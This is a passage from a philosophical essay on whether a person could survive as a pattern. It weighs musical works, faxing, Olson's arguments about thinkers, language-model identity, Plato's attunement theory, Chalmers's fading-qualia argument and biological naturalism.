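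The comparison is weaker for pauses. A piece can go unplayed for a century, and people survive dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia. But a sleeping person has a living body and an active brain, whereas nothing needs to be happening to a piece between performances. Davies calls the existence of musical works "very gappy" and says people exist continuously, unless we treat them as purely mental.

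Repeatability supports the comparison but creates a problem for patternists. They want a person's pattern to be able to occur again in new matter. If it can, it seems that it could also occur in two places at once, as the invention does when pianists in Leipzig and Tokyo play it at the same time. Nobody has to ask which performance is the real invention, but if two men woke up remembering the traveller's life, they would want to know which of them owned his house.

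Musical works also lack experiences, so a work can survive without preserving anything that most people hope to keep by surviving. For the same reason, it doesn't matter to the work whether anyone performs it. If every score and recording of the invention burned and everyone forgot it, music lovers would lose something, but the invention would not suffer or miss out on anything.

This may be why we are relaxed about the identity of musical works. Stravinsky rewrote *Petrushka* so that he could collect royalties, and we can call the result a new version without worrying about whether the old ballet survived. Davies writes, "The world of musical works can be an untidy place." Someone about to press the green button will probably want a clearer answer about their own survival.

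A score or a tradition also sets a standard for a work, so the work can be played wrongly. People have no such standard. You may behave badly or out of character, but you can't get yourself wrong the way a pianist gets an invention wrong. Even if genes are compared to a score, as Lochhead (2020) does in *Identifying Musical Works of Art*, a person has to correspond to a performance rather than to the work, because identical twins have nearly the same genes and are two people. Lochhead likewise compares a performance to the organism that develops from genetic instructions, and notes that the same instructions can produce different but equally healthy organisms.

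Finally, a work doesn't learn from its performances. A pianist who has played the invention a thousand times plays it differently from a beginner, but the invention itself is the same. Some works do change, but composers and players make the changes. The Balinese piece *Teruna jaya* exists in many variants, and Bruckner often revised symphonies that he had already published. A person's pattern changes because of what happens to the person, and a pattern that could not change in this way would hardly be a mind.

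### A work, a performance or an improvisation?

A performance is like a person in ways that a work is not. It happens once, it begins and ends, and it is a process distinct from any record of it. But the patternist chose music because a work can move between instruments, players and places, and it is much less clear that a performance can. If a string snaps and the pianist finishes the invention on another piano, most people would probably say that it was one interrupted performance. Suppose the pianist stops halfway and phones a colleague in Tokyo, who plays the rest at exactly the same speed and volume. We could call that one performance in two cities or halves of two different performances, and the comparison gives us no way to choose.

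An improvisation is closer still, because it follows no score. Levinson says an improviser chooses notes without setting a rule for anyone else, and Davies counts free improvisation as music without a work. In each phrase, the player can respond to the one before it, including any mistakes, which a recording of the improvisation can't do.

Dodd gives Keith Jarrett's Köln concerts as an example of purely improvised music. Someone could write down every note Jarrett played and give the pages to another pianist, whose performance would repeat the notes without being the original improvisation. A patternist can fairly reply that the man on Mars continues the traveller's life rather than repeating it. So suppose the second pianist knows exactly how Jarrett plays, takes over in the middle of a phrase, and continues just as Jarrett would have. The music goes on without a break, and a listener with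 closed eyes wouldn't notice the change.

Whether an improvisation is still the same one seems to depend on whether a change of player matters. The comparison fails here because a person's thoughts have no separate player. The brain is the nearest thing to both the pianist and the piano, so replacing it replaces both. Exchanging one piano for another seems harmless partly because the same pianist can play either.

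## Can an abstract pattern think, change or die?

Nothing separate from a person thinks their thoughts in the way a musician plays a tune, so a person must be something that thinks. If pattern identity is right, a person must also be something that can get to Mars when only a radio signal is sent there. Few things seem able to do both, since a brain can't be sent by radio and a tune, which can be, can't think.

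### The fax machine

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, recalls wondering as a child how a fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line and why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine scans the marks on the page and sends instructions, which a second machine uses to print the same marks on its own paper. Uploading a video works the same way, which is why the video is still on your phone afterwards. So does Parfit's teletransporter, despite its name, since none of the traveller's matter goes to Mars.

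Goldwater's argument runs from these machines to the nature of persons:

1. To fax or upload something is to send information, which the receiver uses to make a copy.
2. Material objects, such as sheets of paper and brains, can't travel in this way. Only information can.
3. So a person could travel in this way only by being information, rather than the body or brain that stores it.
4. Information is abstract, and an abstract object can have many instances at once.
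5. So anyone who could travel in this way would be an abstract object, with as many instances as a book has copies.

Someone might object to the second step that people fax letters, and that a letter is a material thing. Goldwater answers that a faxed letter would be a very odd material thing. It would consist of paper, then a signal, then paper again, and would be invisible and almost weightless on the way. It would also be in two places at once, because the sender still has it. It is simpler to say that the letter, in this sense, is abstract and that both sheets carry it.

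Books and paintings differ in the same way. Scanning a novel into Google Books preserves the novel, while scanning a painting preserves only an image of it. Goodman traced a similar contrast to musical and literary notation, but Goldwater explains it by saying that a book is abstract and a painting is a particular object.

Goldwater claims only that people would have to be like books for uploading to work, not that they are. Most theories of personal identity take a person to be one particular thing. Even the theory that people go where their memories go supports uploading less than it seems to, because there are two ways of moving a memory. A brain transplant moves the thing that holds the memories, which is like posting a letter. So does the transfer of a prince's soul into a cobbler's body in Locke's story. A scanner only reproduces what the memories contain, which is like faxing a letter.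 Many people feel that the prince goes where his soul goes, but that doesn't show that reproducing the contents of his memories would move him too.

The third step of the argument is open to doubt, because it assumes that a person could reach Mars only by being what the signal carries. A strike can spread from Leeds to Bradford by telephone, though the calls don't carry the strike itself. Unlike a novel, the strike is a single event with a date. A patternist could say that the traveller's life spreads to Mars in a similar way. Goldwater would presumably answer that the signal starts a new life there, just as a fax produces a new sheet of paper. The comparison with faxes can't settle which description is right, because that depends on what sort of thing has the life.

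### Must a thought have a thinker?

Philosophers who ask whether computers could think usually focus on whether anything a computer does would count as thought. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this largely neglects the question of what the thinker would be. Just as movement requires something that moves, thought requires something that thinks, and that thing must have a definite nature. Either it consists of matter or it doesn't, and if it does, some atoms are parts of it and others are not, perhaps with a few borderline cases. Philosophers often avoid the question by saying that a "system" thinks or that a machine "implements" a mind, without saying whether the machine itself has the mind.

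Olson argues against the idea that there could be thoughts nobody thinks. He says that his own thoughts belong to someone, and that if anyone is thinking them, he is. If thoughts could occur in a computer without a thinker, they could occur in a human being without one too. Everything could then be just as it is now even if you didn't exist, so you would have no good reason to believe that you do. Olson grants that it isn't mad to doubt one's own existence, but he sees no reason strong enough to justify doing so. Patternists have little to gain from denying that there are thinkers, since their view is supposed to explain how a thinker might survive.

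### The person as a type

People act, feel, begin, change and end, but types don't seem to do any of these things. This is a problem for the view that the thinker is the pattern itself, understood as a type. A person who was a type would have the same trouble with beginning and ending as a musical work on Dodd's theory. The view does fit Goldwater's argument, because a type can have an instance on Mars without travelling there.

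Change is just as hard to explain. When you rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, they stop having the square pattern, but the pattern itself doesn't become round. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, concludes that a pattern changes only in the way the number seventeen changes when someone takes away one of seventeen chairs, where the number itself stays the same. Olson is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, which is a real change in him, so he can't be a pattern of this kind.

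He also asks which pattern he would be. His body has many patterns at any moment, including the position of his limbs and the flow of food through his gut, and presumably those don't think. A patternist might answer that being conscious is just having a certain pattern. But the organism has that pattern, so on this answer the organism is conscious, and an organism can't be sent by radio. To avoid this, the patternist has to say that the pattern thinks and the organism that has it does not.

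The same difficulties arise for the idea that an intelligent computer program would itself be a thinker. Olson imagines a company selling a program for thinking, Think 1.3. The program exists as soon as someone writes down its instructions, so the thinker could exist before anyone built a computer. One could say that it exists then but doesn't think until a computer runs it. But suppose two computers run Think 1.3, and the thinker on one is happy while the thinker on the other is not. There is only one program, so the same thinker is both happy and not happy.

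Goldwater offers the patternist some replies. Perhaps abstract objects can change, since an author can revise a book itself and not just a copy of it. A follower of Descartes who believes that he is a soul, and that only his body runs, can still truthfully say "I can run fast." Similarly, a person who is an abstract object might think because one of that object's bodies thinks. Goldwater is also not troubled by the question of which pattern a person is, since we can equally ask whether *Moby-Dick* is the text with or without a certain comma.

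The reply about running helps with Think 1.3, because a thinker could be happy on one computer and unhappy on another, much as a song can be loud in one hall and quiet in the next. But the follower of Descartes says that only the running is done by his body, and that he does the thinking himself. If a person is a type, the body has to do the thinking too, and the person thinks only in the sense that a body does it for them. This is a serious drawback, because most people who hope to survive hope to go on having experiences, not to be something whose instances have them. The comma doesn't help much either, since Olson's main worry is why any pattern should think, rather than which of several similar ones does.

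Parfit objected that it would be inappropriate to love a type, which couldn't love you back. Goldwater answers that people love symphonies, and that if one person is a type then everyone is, so the lover would be a type too. These replies are fair up to a point, but loving a symphony doesn't involve worrying about whether it is in pain, as loving a person does.

### The person as a token

A token of the pattern, meaning a concrete instance of it, could have a headache, change and die, but we still need to know what kind of thing the token is. Every concrete object is an instance of some pattern, so Olson calls the claim that a person is such an instance "entirely harmless". If the token is a living human body, the patternist and the animalist agree about what we are, and the patternist still has to explain how a body could travel to Mars by telegraph. Olson thinks that no stone, shoe or dog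 could travel that way, because a material thing can replace all its matter bit by bit but not all at once.

Olson thinks the best candidate for an artificial thinker is likewise a material thing, either a computer or some part of one. He calls this the computer-hardware view. It is the counterpart of animalism, the view that a human thinker is an animal.

The hardware view has some awkward results. If your desktop computer ran a thinking program for an hour, the computer itself would think for an hour and then become mindless again. Many people would prefer to say that starting the program created someone and erasing it destroyed them. They might also want to say that the thinker could move to a new computer if someone transferred all the data. On the hardware view, the transfer would leave the old computer without a mind and give the new one false memories. Olson already rejects psychological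 continuity as an account of human survival, so he can accept this. A patternist can't, because the man on Mars would then have false memories too.

It is also hard to say where such a thinker would begin and end. On one account that Olson considers, your hand is part of you and your glove isn't, because only your hand takes part in the life of your body. A computer has no life in this sense. Nobody thinks the mouse or the power cable would be part of the thinker, so perhaps its parts would be whatever is directly involved in its thinking. The thinker would then be a thin, spidery thing weighing an ounce or two. If the same rule applied to us, we wouldn't have hands, or even blood vessels in our brains. Seeing a face and remembering a name also use different parts of the brain, so under this rule the thing that sees your face couldn't also remember your name.

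One possible reply is that the processor, the whole computer, and the computer together with the desk all think equally. Olson points out that mass, shape and temperature don't carry over from part to whole in this way. If thinking does, it may be because talk of thoughts is only a useful way of predicting behaviour, as when we say that a photocopier thinks it is out of paper. Then there would be no deep difference between a thinking computer and a thermostat.

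### The person as a process

A process doesn't have to consist of a fixed set of atoms, and Wiener's flame and Moravec's "pattern and process" suggest that a person might be a process. The electrical activity in a computer running Think 1.3 begins when the program starts, changes from moment to moment, and stops when someone switches the computer off. Two computers running the program contain two such processes, so one can be happy while the other is not.

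Olson thinks that saying a collection of thoughts thinks is like saying that dances dance. A process in the brain is something the brain does, and if the brain is engaged in thinking, it is hard to see how it could fail to think. If the brain does think, there is no need for a second thinker made up of its activities.

The joke is less damaging than it seems, because some processes do act. A wildfire, for example, is a process that spreads and destroys houses. It is harder to believe that a process could be in pain. A patternist could say that the brain thinks only in the sense that a thinking process is going on in it. Olson would say that the process thinks, if at all, only because the brain does. Ordinary speech fits Olson's view better, but people have rarely needed to distinguish the brain from the process.

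A bolder patternist could deny any difference between things and processes, so that a stone is a process like a fire, only slower. Olson notes that the dancer would then be the dance, at least while it lasts, so if she weighed 140 pounds and was fond of newts, the dance would also weigh 140 pounds and be fond of newts. He doesn't claim to refute this position, and concedes that philosophers understand process theories poorly.

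Counting processes is also difficult. Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, imagines ten computers running the same intelligent program with the same input. An eleventh computer watches them and would correct any that diverged from the others, but none ever does. There seem to be ten thinkers, since two people could by chance think all the same thoughts and still be two people. Yet the ten computers depend on one another so closely that they could also count as one. Pruss argues that the number of persons is an objective fact. Since such questions probably have no objective answer for computers, Pruss concludes that computers are probably not persons. The argument gives a reason to doubt that they are, but similar questions arise about humans, including people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, a case Pruss sets aside.

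Even if a process can think, it doesn't follow that the traveller reaches Mars. The process in his brain stops when the scanner destroys his brain, and another begins on Mars about an hour later. It is a separate question whether the two are parts of one process, as a strike in two cities may be one strike.

### The person as a whole with temporal parts

Some philosophers think objects have parts in time as well as in space, so that Barry Manilow's adolescence is a part of him much as his nose is. Many of them also think that any things, however scattered, make up a larger thing. Olson's example is an object composed of Plato's nose, Manilow's adolescence and the Soviet Union.

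If both claims are true, there is an object that consists of the traveller until the scan and the man on Mars afterwards. It thinks at a given time because the part that exists then thinks, and it changes by having different parts at different times. Nothing material has to cross space, because the object has its earlier parts on Earth and its later parts on Mars. Olson thinks this may be the best defence of uploading. It also avoids Goldwater's conclusion that whoever travels by signal must be abstract.

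But there are too many such objects, including one that consists of you until midnight and your neighbour after that. If you knew that someone was going to shoot you at dawn, this object's survival would be no comfort. Goldwater similarly points out that the existence of an object made up of Napoleon and the International Space Station doesn't show that Napoleon became a space station.

So the patternist needs a rule for which of these objects are people. David Lewis developed the usual proposal, that a person's stages must be connected by the right sort of psychological links. Napoleon and the space station fail that test, while the traveller and the man on Mars may pass it. Goldwater's example shows only that having temporal parts isn't enough to make an object a person. But Olson doubts that copying provides the right sort of link. He thinks two stages belong to one person only if the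 earlier has a selfish reason to care about the later, though he isn't very confident that copying fails to provide such a reason.

This view also makes the answer less deep than most people expect. The man on Mars is the present stage of two objects, one that began with the traveller's birth and one that began when the machine built him. Both exist, whatever anyone believes about survival. If Olson is right, which of them is a person is a question about how we use the word "person".

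Another problem is that there are too many thinkers. If a temporal part of a computer thinks today, the whole computer thinks today as well. So just before someone transfers the data to another machine, there are two thinkers. One will move to the new machine, and the other will stay behind and lose the ability to think. They share all their present thoughts, so neither can easily tell which one it is.

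### The person and the body as statue and clay

If a sculptor kneads a lump of clay into the shape of Descartes, many people would say she has made a statue that didn't exist before. Squashing the clay destroys the statue but not the lump. If she replaces an arm with fresh clay, the same statue is then made of a different lump. Lynne Rudder Baker and Sydney Shoemaker think a person is related to an organism as the statue is to the clay, and that a person could survive without keeping any of the same matter. On this view, an organism could constitute a person for fifty years and a computer could constitute the same person after that.

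A person of this kind is a material thing, and can act, feel, begin, change and end. But the view implies that two things can consist of exactly the same matter and have very different minds. The organism in your chair has your brain, surroundings and history. If it thinks too, there are two thinkers in the chair, and you can't tell which one you are. If it doesn't, it is what philosophers call a zombie, a thing physically just like a conscious being but with no experiences. Olson thinks anyone who doubts that zombies exist should reject the view.

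Its defenders can reply that things can share all their matter without sharing all their properties. For example, a statue may be well made when the clay it consists of is not. But whether a statue is well made depends partly on what the sculptor was trying to do, whereas pain seems to depend on what is happening in the body, which would be the same for both.

The comparison also gives little support to the idea that people survive teletransportation. The statue survives the loss of its arm because the rest of it stays where it is, but an identical statue cast on Mars would seem to be a new one, like the engineer's second whirlpool. A defender of the constitution view can insist that people differ from statues in this respect, but the view doesn't explain why people would survive such a change, so the defender has to add that as an assumption.

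On both the constitution view and the temporal-parts view, a person is a material thing whose survival depends on a pattern, not the pattern itself. A patternist who mainly wants to survive the green button may be happy to accept that.

### Language models

Philosophers now ask these questions about real computers. A large language model produces text by running a conversation through its weights, an enormous set of numbers fixed during training. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once. If there is a thinker here, it might be the weights, the running instance, the conversation, or the character that seems to be speaking.

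Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "virtual entities" tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the abstract model, the function that the weights and the program define, for reasons much like Olson's. The model is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation. It also produces such different behaviour in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

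A more promising candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model running on one conversation, whichever machines run it. But some chatbots switch models mid-conversation, and Chalmers thinks the conversation partner can survive the switch, so he prefers what he calls a thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of short slices of running instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the one before. This is close to the temporal-parts view, with a transcript in place of the radio signal.

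Chalmers claims only that threads have quasi-beliefs, which something has if it behaves in a way that we can interpret as believing. He admits that this standard is easy to meet, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat meets it. So a thread may be what people talk to without being a thinker in Olson's sense. Congdon also doubts that a thread has much unity, because someone could in principle switch between two companies' models at every word and probably still get coherent answers.

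The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because almost nothing connects one step of a conversation to the next except the text. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on stored internal states from earlier in the conversation. When researchers asked the chatbot Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", it had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the next line, which guided the words that followed. In another model, which had come to describe itself as conscious, Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored states but not the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it suggests that the text isn't all that connects one step to the next.

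A new model can't use the old one's stored states, so Beckmann and Butlin conclude, against Chalmers, that switching models probably creates a new mind. When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server usually rebuilds the states from the transcript, almost exactly as they were. This real case raises the same question as the imagined traveller's. Beckmann and Butlin think the result could be described either as the same virtual instance, reconstructed, or as a new one that begins by repeating its predecessor's history.

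They also take seriously the idea that the mind is a character, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play. One mind could then be present on every server where a model plays that character. Two users could tell it contradictory things, and it would believe both, much as Think 1.3 was both happy and unhappy. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a mind might have many branches with different experiences, and that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. To avoid the problems of abstract types, they identify the mind with mechanisms in running models rather than with the weights as such. But they concede that nothing like memory connects the branches, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a mind's parts must be psychologically connected.

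Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also favour characters, but locate them in the exchange between user and model. They think Birch is wrong to look for the character inside the machines. They compare the character to a glider in the Game of Life, a computer grid on which simple rules turn squares on and off. A glider is a shape that moves across the grid while no square moves, and anyone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen without checking every square. If we can predict a conversation efficiently only by assuming that the character has beliefs and desires, Keeling and Street think it plausible that the character really has them.

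This is probably the closest anyone in the debate comes to saying that a thinker is a pattern. It depends on Keeling and Street's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that something has thoughts if we can usefully predict it by treating it as a thinker. Olson would object that treating thermostats and photocopiers as thinkers also gives useful predictions. Keeling and Street can answer that we have simpler ways to predict a thermostat. But they leave open whether a character is conscious, which someone hoping to survive as a pattern would most want to know.

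## Does a mind's pattern need a particular kind of material?

Whether a pattern could be conscious may depend on the material that carries it. Philosophers have argued about this since antiquity, and one of the earliest arguments uses a musical instrument.

### The lyre

In Plato's *Phaedo* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates argues shortly before his execution that the soul outlives the body because it is invisible and more like divine, unchanging things than like bodies, which fall apart. His friend Simmias objects that the same argument would apply to a lyre. The attunement of a well-tuned lyre is also invisible, beautiful and divine, while the wood and strings are bodies that decay. By Socrates' reasoning, the attunement of a smashed lyre would have to survive somewhere until long after the wood had rotted, which is absurd.

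Simmias adds that the soul may really be an attunement of this kind. On this view, heat, cold, moisture and dryness hold the body together as tension holds the strings, and the soul is the right blend of them. (Fowler calls it a "harmony". *The Attunement Theory of the Soul in the Phaedo*, by Iwata, uses "attunement", which is clearer because Simmias seems to mean how the strings are tuned rather than the music they play.) When illness makes the body too slack or too taut, the soul perishes before the body does.

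Socrates has three replies. First, Simmias has already agreed that learning is the recollection of what the soul knew before birth. An attunement can't exist before its lyre, so he has to give up one of the two beliefs, and he gives up the idea that the soul is an attunement. Second, Socrates argues that a lyre can be more or less in tune, but no soul is more of a soul than another. If souls were attunements, they would all be equally in tune, and so equally good if goodness is attunement and wickedness discord. Third, an attunement only follows the state of the strings, but a soul can oppose the body, as when a thirsty person refuses to drink.

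The reply from recollection will persuade only people who think they existed before birth. The reply about goodness fails to distinguish between different kinds of order, since two healthy brains can be equally well organised as brains and belong to people of very different character. The point about thirst is better, but it counts more against comparing a mind to a lyre than against the idea that a mind is a pattern. A lyre can't control its own parts, but an organised system can, as Wiener's example of body temperature shows.

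In Simmias's comparison, an attunement needs strings, and patternists agree that a person needs some material. But the attunement doesn't need one particular set of strings, since a musician can tune a second lyre to the same intervals. The strings needn't be gut either, since nylon and steel also hold a tuning, though wool would not. Patternists think minds are similar, and deny that a person needs one particular body or even living tissue.

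The other objector in the dialogue, Cebes, compares the soul to a weaver who wears out many cloaks but dies before the last one wears out. The body is always decaying, he says, and the soul is always weaving it anew. But outlasting a great deal of matter doesn't show that the soul could exist without its last body.

If a mind's pattern needs a particular kind of material, that matters little for Parfit's traveller, because the machine on Mars builds an ordinary human body from the usual elements. It matters far more for anyone who hopes to survive in a computer.

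### Functionalism

Most arguments that a computer could carry a mind start from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state tends to be caused by injury and to cause distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Many materials might have such a state, so functionalists usually accept multiple realisability. This doesn't mean that every material would work. Seth (2025) points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that some may be unable to perform the necessary functions.

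Computational functionalism is a narrower view, which holds that the roles that matter are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion to treating it as the same as functionalism. A functionalist could hold, for example, that the role of pain includes its effects on hormones. A computer that only processed data about hormones would then not be in pain, even though pain would still be defined by its role.

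Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines functional organisation more exactly. You specify it by listing a system's parts and the states each part can be in. You then state how each part's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the parts, and how the outputs depend on those states. You don't have to say what the parts are made of. Chalmers defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same organisation, in fine enough detail, has exactly the same kind of experience. The detail must be fine enough to determine how the system would behave, which in a brain probably means going down to the neurons.

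Many people find it hard to believe that anything organised like a brain would be conscious, whatever it is made of. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle reproduce a brain's organisation, and John Searle made the same point about water pipes. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, yet they do. Neither side's intuitions settle the matter, so he offers two thought experiments.

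### Fading and dancing qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, qualia. Chalmers's fading-qualia argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organisation as you but no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could turn your brain into Robot's by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would.
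3. Your organisation, and so your behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
4. Along the way, your experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
5. It is unlikely to vanish suddenly, because replacing a single neuron would then switch off a rich experience.
6. It is unlikely to fade, because a rational person halfway through would be completely wrong about their own experience.
7. So Robot probably has experience after all.

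Chalmers illustrates the sixth step with Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink where you would see bright red uniforms, and feels a mild twinge where you would have a throbbing headache. Yet he raves about the colours and complains about the noise. His reasoning is as sound as yours, unlike that of some brain-damaged patients who insist that they can see when they are blind.

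In Searle's version of the halfway case, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could be having this new thought, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are having it.

Even if Robot has experiences, he might see blue where you see red. The dancing-qualia argument is meant to exclude this. It divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Since red and blue are so different, at least one stage must make a noticeable difference to experience. Surgeons build the silicon circuit for that stage and install it as a backup beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch between them. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on the desk changes colour for the patient. But the patient's organisation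 stays the same, so the patient notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than the story of Joe, although Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the better of the two.

Chalmers keeps the switched part small because replacing half the brain, he says, might create a new person, who would notice no change. This matters to patternists because the arguments concern what kind of experience a silicon brain would have, and don't show that the person having it would be you.

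### Which steps do critics reject?

Block rejects the sixth step. If experience depends on the brain's material, the chips have damaged Joe's ability to tell what he is experiencing, so he isn't working properly. Chalmers says Joe works as well as you do because his organisation is the same. But as Block argues, this begs the question by assuming that only a change in organisation could count as a malfunction. Mogensen finds Block's objection understandable but still thinks there is something bizarre about Joe, and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

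Block's objection also limits what the experiment could show if surgeons ever did it. Chalmers predicts that the patient would report no change, and thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the chips guarantee the same words, so the patient would report no change whether or not there was one.

Mogensen himself objects to the fourth step. Suppose the vivid experience of watching the game is identical to a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, just as water is liquid H₂O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. As the chips go in, the overall pattern stays the same, so it never becomes the pattern for some dimmer experience. But it becomes unclear whether the thing with the pattern is still a brain. The word "brain" has no sharp boundary, so halfway along there is no fact about whether Joe has the vivid experience, though he definitely has no other. By the end he definitely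 has none, but his experience never fades to pink along the way, and no single neuron's replacement ends it.

This avoids both of Chalmers's unwelcome options, but it relies on two assumptions that Mogensen calls plausible but controversial: that consciousness has vague boundaries, and that each experience involves the brain as a whole. It also means there could be no fact about whether Joe has a headache, which is harder to accept when the headache is one's own.

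The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith disputes the second step. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith argues that non-living parts could never behave exactly like neurons, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine details of timing all affect what neurons do. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes and that silicon parts would have to detect in an unmanageable number of places. Seth adds that some neurons apparently fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. A chip has no such build-up, so it could fire at the right moments only by keeping track of chemistry it doesn't have.

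Chalmers can answer that his principle is about what would happen if a silicon system had the brain's organisation. If no silicon system could have that organisation, the principle might still be true, but it would be little use to someone hoping to live on in silicon, because nobody could make the transfer.

### Storms and calculators

Searle also objected that simulating something is different from producing it. As Seth puts it, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A storm consists of wind and water, and the computer contains neither. The reply that simulated people in the simulated storm would feel wet doesn't help, because it assumes that computation is enough for feeling.

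A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. Simulating a computation performs that computation, so comparing a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet, works only if experience is more like rain than like arithmetic. Nobody has shown whether it is.

Music falls somewhere in between. A digital piano calculates the sound of strings it doesn't have, and it can play Bach's invention. But without a loudspeaker, it could calculate the whole piece correctly and make no sound.

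### Biological naturalism

Seth defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and extends it to how we perceive our own bodies. He also argues that brains lack the division between software and hardware that makes a program easy to move. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on different machines, but brains didn't evolve to meet that requirement. The brain's activity changes its own wiring, chemicals drift between cells, and every neuron has to keep itself alive.

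Silicon can also lack this division. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to find good configurations for reprogrammable chips. Some worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others worked only at certain temperatures, so Thompson tried running the process on chips in fridges set to different temperatures. Anyone who copied only the circuit diagram would have missed part of what made these chips work.

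Whether brains are like Thompson's chips is partly an empirical question. Researchers have begun to measure whether fine detail helps to predict a system's large-scale behaviour once they know its large-scale state. If it doesn't help, a coarser description captures everything relevant to that behaviour. Ordinary computers are designed so that fine detail doesn't help, but Seth suspects that it may help with brains.

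Even if Seth is right about brains, being alive may not be what separates systems that can be conscious from those that can't. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth himself thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

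Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, separate two ways in which biology might matter. In one, a machine might process information exactly as a brain does and still feel nothing because it is made of the wrong material. Block's recent position seems close to this. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he argues that consciousness may need the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations, not only the computations themselves. An electrical circuit and a set of water pipes, for example, can carry out the same logical operation through different physical processes.

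Klatzmann and Doerig think no experiment could support the view that the material matters in itself. Tests of consciousness ultimately depend on what people say and do, and the machine is assumed to say and do the same things. Researchers recently implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who reported seeing simple shapes or flashes. Someone who holds this view would have to wonder whether the patient saw anything or only said so.

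They concede that the view could still be true. A scientist may reasonably ignore a difference that nobody could ever detect, but someone deciding whether to upload themselves can't dismiss it so easily. If the view is true, uploading would end all their experience, and their friends would keep talking to the upload without noticing.

The other possibility is that living tissue can process information in ways that no machine can. This idea is testable and compatible with functionalism, but its defenders have to show both that some ability is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines signals arriving on its branches. Experiments have linked it to consciousness, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that there is little evidence so far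 that anything uniquely biological plays a crucial role in consciousness.

### Mortal computation

Another argument is that even if brains compute, their computations could not be moved to other hardware. Ordinary software is "immortal" in the sense that it can outlast any machine that runs it, but the hardware has to use energy to correct errors so that every 1 stays a 1. A "mortal" computation saves that energy by exploiting the quirks of one particular device, so it ends when that device does. Seth argues that because brains use very little energy, any computations they perform are probably mortal. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since brains could be efficient for other reasons.

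Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, uses this idea to pose a dilemma for uploading. Wang argues that consciousness depends on a process that constantly uses energy, has been shaped by one body's history and gradually wears out. There would be no point in becoming an upload that lacked such a process, because it would not be conscious, and if the upload did have one, the consciousness would belong to "it" and not to "me".

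The second half of the dilemma needs more support than the first. If my thinking relies on the quirks of my neurons, then a program that leaves out those quirks will leave out my thinking. It doesn't follow that a device with the same quirks would be someone else. Parfit's machine records every cell, quirks included, and whether the man on Mars is the traveller is still an open question. Wang also argues that a living body maintains and repairs itself, while an engineer's replacement interrupts that process from outside. This argument is about continuity, and would apply equally to a copy made of flesh.

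### Causes, computations and labels

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, not on whether the system is alive. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains that most people take the theory to be incompatible with functionalism, because it requires a physical causal structure that standard computers lack. A standard computer could simulate every neuron in a brain, but its circuits would still affect one another as computer circuits do. A machine whose parts were physically connected like neurons might be conscious. Patternists could accept this, since a causal structure is also a pattern, but they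 would have to give up the idea that an ordinary computer could carry a conscious mind.

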